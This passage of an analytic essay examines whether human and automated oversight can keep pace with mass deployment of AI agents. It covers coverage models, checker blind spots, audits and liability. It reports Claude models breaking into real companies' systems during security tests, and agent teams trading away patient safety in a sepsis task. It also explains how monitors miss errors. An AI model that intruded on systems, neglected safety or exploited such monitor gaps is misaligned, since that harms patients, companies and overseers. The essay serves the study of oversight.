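A firm might use AI there anyway if other people bear most of the cost of its errors. Suppose 5% of tasks contain an error, and a $75 check on each task would find every one. An undetected error costs the firm $500 and other people $5,000. Skipping the check saves the firm $75 per task and loses it $25 on average, so it comes out ahead. But the average loss to everyone, including the firm, is $275 per task, which is more than the check would have cost.

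The argument depends on several assumptions, some weaker than others. One is that human time will always limit checking, which is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check a machine can run, such as a software test, as execution rather than verification, so verification includes only the checks that only people can do. How many of those remain is an empirical question, and the answer varies. Software already screens coding agents' commands better than people do, but Epoch AI's staff still had to judge whether a draft was good enough.

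The formula for the cost to verify also includes a cost of risk, rather than labour, for the whole feedback delay, because someone is liable for an error until it is discovered. Longer delays need not take up proportionally more of experts' time, since an investor, for example, can wait for news of twenty companies at once.

The model's assumption that unverified work adds nothing to useful output is too pessimistic. If 95% of unchecked tasks are correct, most of them are useful, and the harm depends on the effects of the errors in the other 5%.

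Catalini and colleagues measure the danger by subtracting the share of tasks people can afford to verify from the share AI can do. This difference can understate the danger. If AI can do half of all tasks and people can afford to verify half, the difference is zero, even if the two halves don't overlap and nobody can afford to check anything AI does.

The most worrying prediction is that automation will shrink the supply of people who can review the machines' work. People become experts by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer future reviewers. Senior staff also help to replace themselves when they turn what they know into training data. Both effects are plausible and would make it harder to add reviewers just when firms need more of them.

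### An illustrative model of coverage

The following model uses a few growth rates to illustrate how quickly coverage could fall, and is not a forecast. It starts with Epoch AI's central estimate of 7 million AI workers for OpenAI and assumes one hour of human review for every 100 hours of AI work, which takes 70,000 full-time reviewers. If each reviewer checks work as fast as one AI worker produces it, coverage starts at 1%. If reviewers were four times faster, coverage would start at 4% but fall at the same rate.

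Inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, and better algorithms let the same chips do three times as much work each year, so the number of AI workers grows 10.2-fold. The number of reviewers grows by half each year, which is already fast for a skilled occupation. Then

coverage after t years = starting coverage × (growth in reviewers × growth in review speed / growth in AI work)^t

With these numbers, the number of AI workers grows 10.2-fold each year and the number of reviewers grows 1.5-fold, so coverage falls by a factor of 6.8 each year, or about 46 in two years. By then there would be 728 million AI workers and 157,500 reviewers. Keeping coverage at 1% would take 7.3 million reviewers.

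The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Coverage after two years | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.022% | 46-fold |
| No efficiency gains, only more chips | 0.19% | 5-fold |
| Chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.040% | 25-fold |
| Number of reviewers doubles every year | 0.038% | 26-fold |
| No new reviewers | 0.010% | 104-fold |
| Each reviewer's speed doubles every year | 0.087% | 12-fold |
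| AI work only doubles every year | 0.56% | 1.8-fold |

Efficiency affects the result more than any other technical input, and it is the least certain. If customers use the savings to run better models instead of more copies, the number of AI workers grows only as fast as the supply of chips, and coverage falls fivefold.

Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is 400,000 to around 300 million AI workers, so 70,000 reviewers could mean starting coverage anywhere from 17.5% to 0.02%. Coverage falls by the same factor whatever the true starting number is.

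The model also assumes that firms use all the new capacity, which may be its weakest assumption. The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on it.

### What automated checkers can take over

Automated checkers run on the same kind of chips as the agents, so their capacity can grow just as fast. If checking a task takes a tenth of the computing power needed to do it, a company that checks everything uses about 9% of its chips for checking, whether it runs a thousand agents or a billion. People then see only the cases that the checkers flag.

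The number of flagged cases still grows with the amount of work. Suppose each AI worker finishes ten tasks a day and each reviewer, spending five minutes per case, handles 96. The 7 million AI workers then finish 70 million tasks a day, and the 70,000 reviewers can check 6.7 million of them, so the reviewers can keep up as long as the software flags no more than 9.6% of tasks. Two years later, under the starting assumptions, that limit falls to 0.21%.

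*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic ran after Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. At five minutes each, one person would have needed about 380 working years to read those, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

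If the software in the example also flagged 1.9% of tasks, handling the flagged cases would take about 14,000 reviewers at first and 1.45 million after two years. A second automated stage that sent reviewers only one flagged case in 100 would reduce the later number to about 14,500.

Each filter that reduces people's workload also misses some real errors. If both stages catch 90% of the serious errors that reach them, together they catch 81%. With one serious error per 1,000 tasks, about 13,000 a day would go uncaught at the start and 1.4 million a day after two years.

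A company can instead have two checkers examine everything and act on a flag from either. If each misses 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if 8% of all errors are of a kind that neither checker recognises, adding the second checker reduces missed errors from 10% to 8% at best. Catalini and colleagues warn that such shared failures create false confidence when AI is used to verify AI.

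An agent can also miss the same errors as its checker, especially if both run on the same model. Agents often fix the mistakes they recognise, so the errors left in their finished work are disproportionately ones that a similar checker would also miss. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the errors that testers plant. If half of an agent's real errors come from a misconception that the checker shares, and the checker catches only 10% of those and 90% of the rest, it catches 50% overall, and the test with planted errors would not reveal the shortfall.

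Using a checker from another developer should help, though models trained on similar text may share some misconceptions. Companies also need people to examine a random sample of the work that passed, because reviewing only flagged cases would not reveal what the checkers missed.

A checker can also miss a problem because nobody gave it the right material. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set of runs that had internet access. The company noticed the omission while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and the missing runs included the fourth incident.

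### Whether more agents mean more risk

If agents make mistakes independently, ten times as many agents make ten times as many mistakes, so an error rate that is negligible at a small scale can become serious at a large one. A disaster that happens once in a billion tasks would occur about once every two weeks at 70 million tasks a day, and about seven times a day two years later. Testing could hardly rule out such a rate in advance, since being 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion would require about three billion test runs without a disaster.

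Copies of a model are unlikely to make mistakes independently, because they share weights. If one copy has a fault, they all do, and a single unusual event can trigger it in all of them at once. The average number of errors may be the same as if they were independent, but the number on the worst day is much higher.

Working in a team can also change how carefully each agent works. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients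 had sepsis, even perfect software would have cost an average of $1,480 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, software built by teams missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis cases than software built by single agents, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two least capable models.

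A second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests on single agents, or even from tests on a team doing a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, notice that it harmed patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. Once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. But in the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

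More checking within the team did not reliably help. Teams in which agents reviewed one another's work still did worse than single agents, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change anyone's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This made most teams about as safe as a single agent.

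The experiments covered only Claude models, and the two main tasks forced a choice between conflicting goals, which many ordinary jobs don't. A language model also judged which agents had tested, noticed or ignored a problem. Still, the result is evidence against relying on large groups of agents to police themselves. On this evidence, a company that replaces one agent with nine should expect more than nine times the risk unless it gives one agent clear responsibility for safety.

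### Checks from outside the company

No public body could read a meaningful share of this work, but one could estimate the error rate from a random sample. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total amount of work. If inspectors examine 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below one in 1,000, whether the company completed a million tasks or a billion. A team of 150 inspectors could do this in a day if each examined 20 tasks. A small regulator could therefore test whether a company's own checks work, as long as it had enough experts and the company gave it the records.

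Getting the records is the harder part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's August report for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of limits on what the models could do rather than because of safeguards, so this reassurance will not last as models improve.

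METR later got much more access for a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Readers can't examine that evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it. A public inspectorate would also have to weigh secrecy against public scrutiny, though a law could at least guarantee it access.

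### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI, like electricity and the internet, will change the economy over decades (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). That would give oversight much longer to adapt than the coverage model implies. New methods have to become products, people have to learn to use those products, and organisations and laws have to change, and each step can only happen so fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend more of their working time controlling AI.

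A product can be released to millions of people long before most of them use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after the first one was released. In American Medical Association surveys, about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Doctors also answer to malpractice law and professional codes, which discourage careless use where mistakes would do the most harm.

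If they are right, the coverage model should use the rate at which firms hand work to AI rather than the growth in the number of chips. If the amount of AI work doubled each year, coverage would fall only 1.8-fold in two years, and it would rise if AI work grew more slowly than the number of reviewers. Their prediction about jobs also matters, because ten million people moving into checking AI could keep coverage at 1% for about two years even if AI work grew 10.2-fold a year.

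The adoption figures are old, though, and the guide itself contains a counterexample. When OpenAI made GPT-5 choose automatically between quick answers and reasoning by default, use of reasoning rose dramatically without any slow change in users' habits. Anthropic similarly changed the way many programmers supervise their agents when it made automatic approval the default in Claude Code.

Adoption is uneven. Agent use by OpenAI's researchers recently doubled about every month, while developers on GitHub who used autonomous agents released only 30% more software. The share of agent work under oversight could therefore fall sharply at a few companies even if the economy-wide average stays high. These include the companies building the next generation of models, where an unnoticed error could affect every customer.

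The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology, such as regulation. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) makes the same exception.

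They have since moved closer to people who worry about oversight. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but say that institutions need serious reform. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and how well it performs on open-ended tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading agents.

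If AI improves fastest where checking is easy, firms will hand over the most checkable work first, and automated checkers can cover much of it. That gives some reason for optimism about oversight. The danger would come later, as agents move into work where a bad result looks much like a good one.

### Keeping checks in step with deployment

The simplest response is to spend reviewers' time where mistakes would do the most harm. If reviewers can ignore nine-tenths of the work, they can cover the rest ten times as thoroughly. Under the starting assumptions, coverage of that remaining tenth falls back to 1% after about 14 months, or after nearly three years with chip growth alone. Each further tenfold narrowing adds the same amount of time but makes it harder to be sure that the ignored work is harmless.

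Random sampling can help test whether reviewers are ignoring the right things, but it is almost useless for finding very rare disasters. Someone who read 100,000 random transcripts from Anthropic's 481 million would have had about a one in 1,200 chance of seeing any of the four incidents. Finding such incidents requires an automated search of every transcript.

Liability would instead give firms a financial reason to check AI work, so no regulator would have to decide how much checking is enough. If the firm in the earlier example had to pay the full $5,500 for each error, skipping a $75 check would cost it $275 on average, so it would pay for the check. Catalini and colleagues favour this approach and expect a market to develop in which companies insure the results of AI work.

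Liability deters a firm only if victims can trace the harm to it and it can pay. A company worth $10 million that might cause $1 billion of damage has reason to consider only about 1% of that damage. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem, but insurers would need records of agents' errors to set their prices, and few firms keep any.

Governments could also tie deployment to checking capacity, as China's guidelines did for robotaxis by setting a minimum number of remote operators. For AI workers, a fixed ratio would severely limit deployment. If the law required one reviewer for every 100 AI workers and the number of reviewers grew by half each year, 7 million AI workers could grow to only about 16 million in two years, even though there would be enough chips to run 728 million. Firms would also have to meet the same ratio even if they had good automated checkers.

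A better rule would set a standard for results, letting a firm add agents only while its people and software together caught, say, 95% of the serious errors in a regular test. Zoox already does something similar by taking robotaxis off the road when its remote assistants are too busy. The test should include errors that checkers missed in real use and that came to light later, so that it doesn't cover only errors that are easy to catch.

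For ordinary commercial work, liability is probably enough, since firms can compensate customers for a faulty report or a wrong invoice. A capacity rule makes more sense for work such as running power grids or training new models, where a mistake could do more damage than any firm could pay for. It would also be less of a burden there, because it would apply to far fewer agents.
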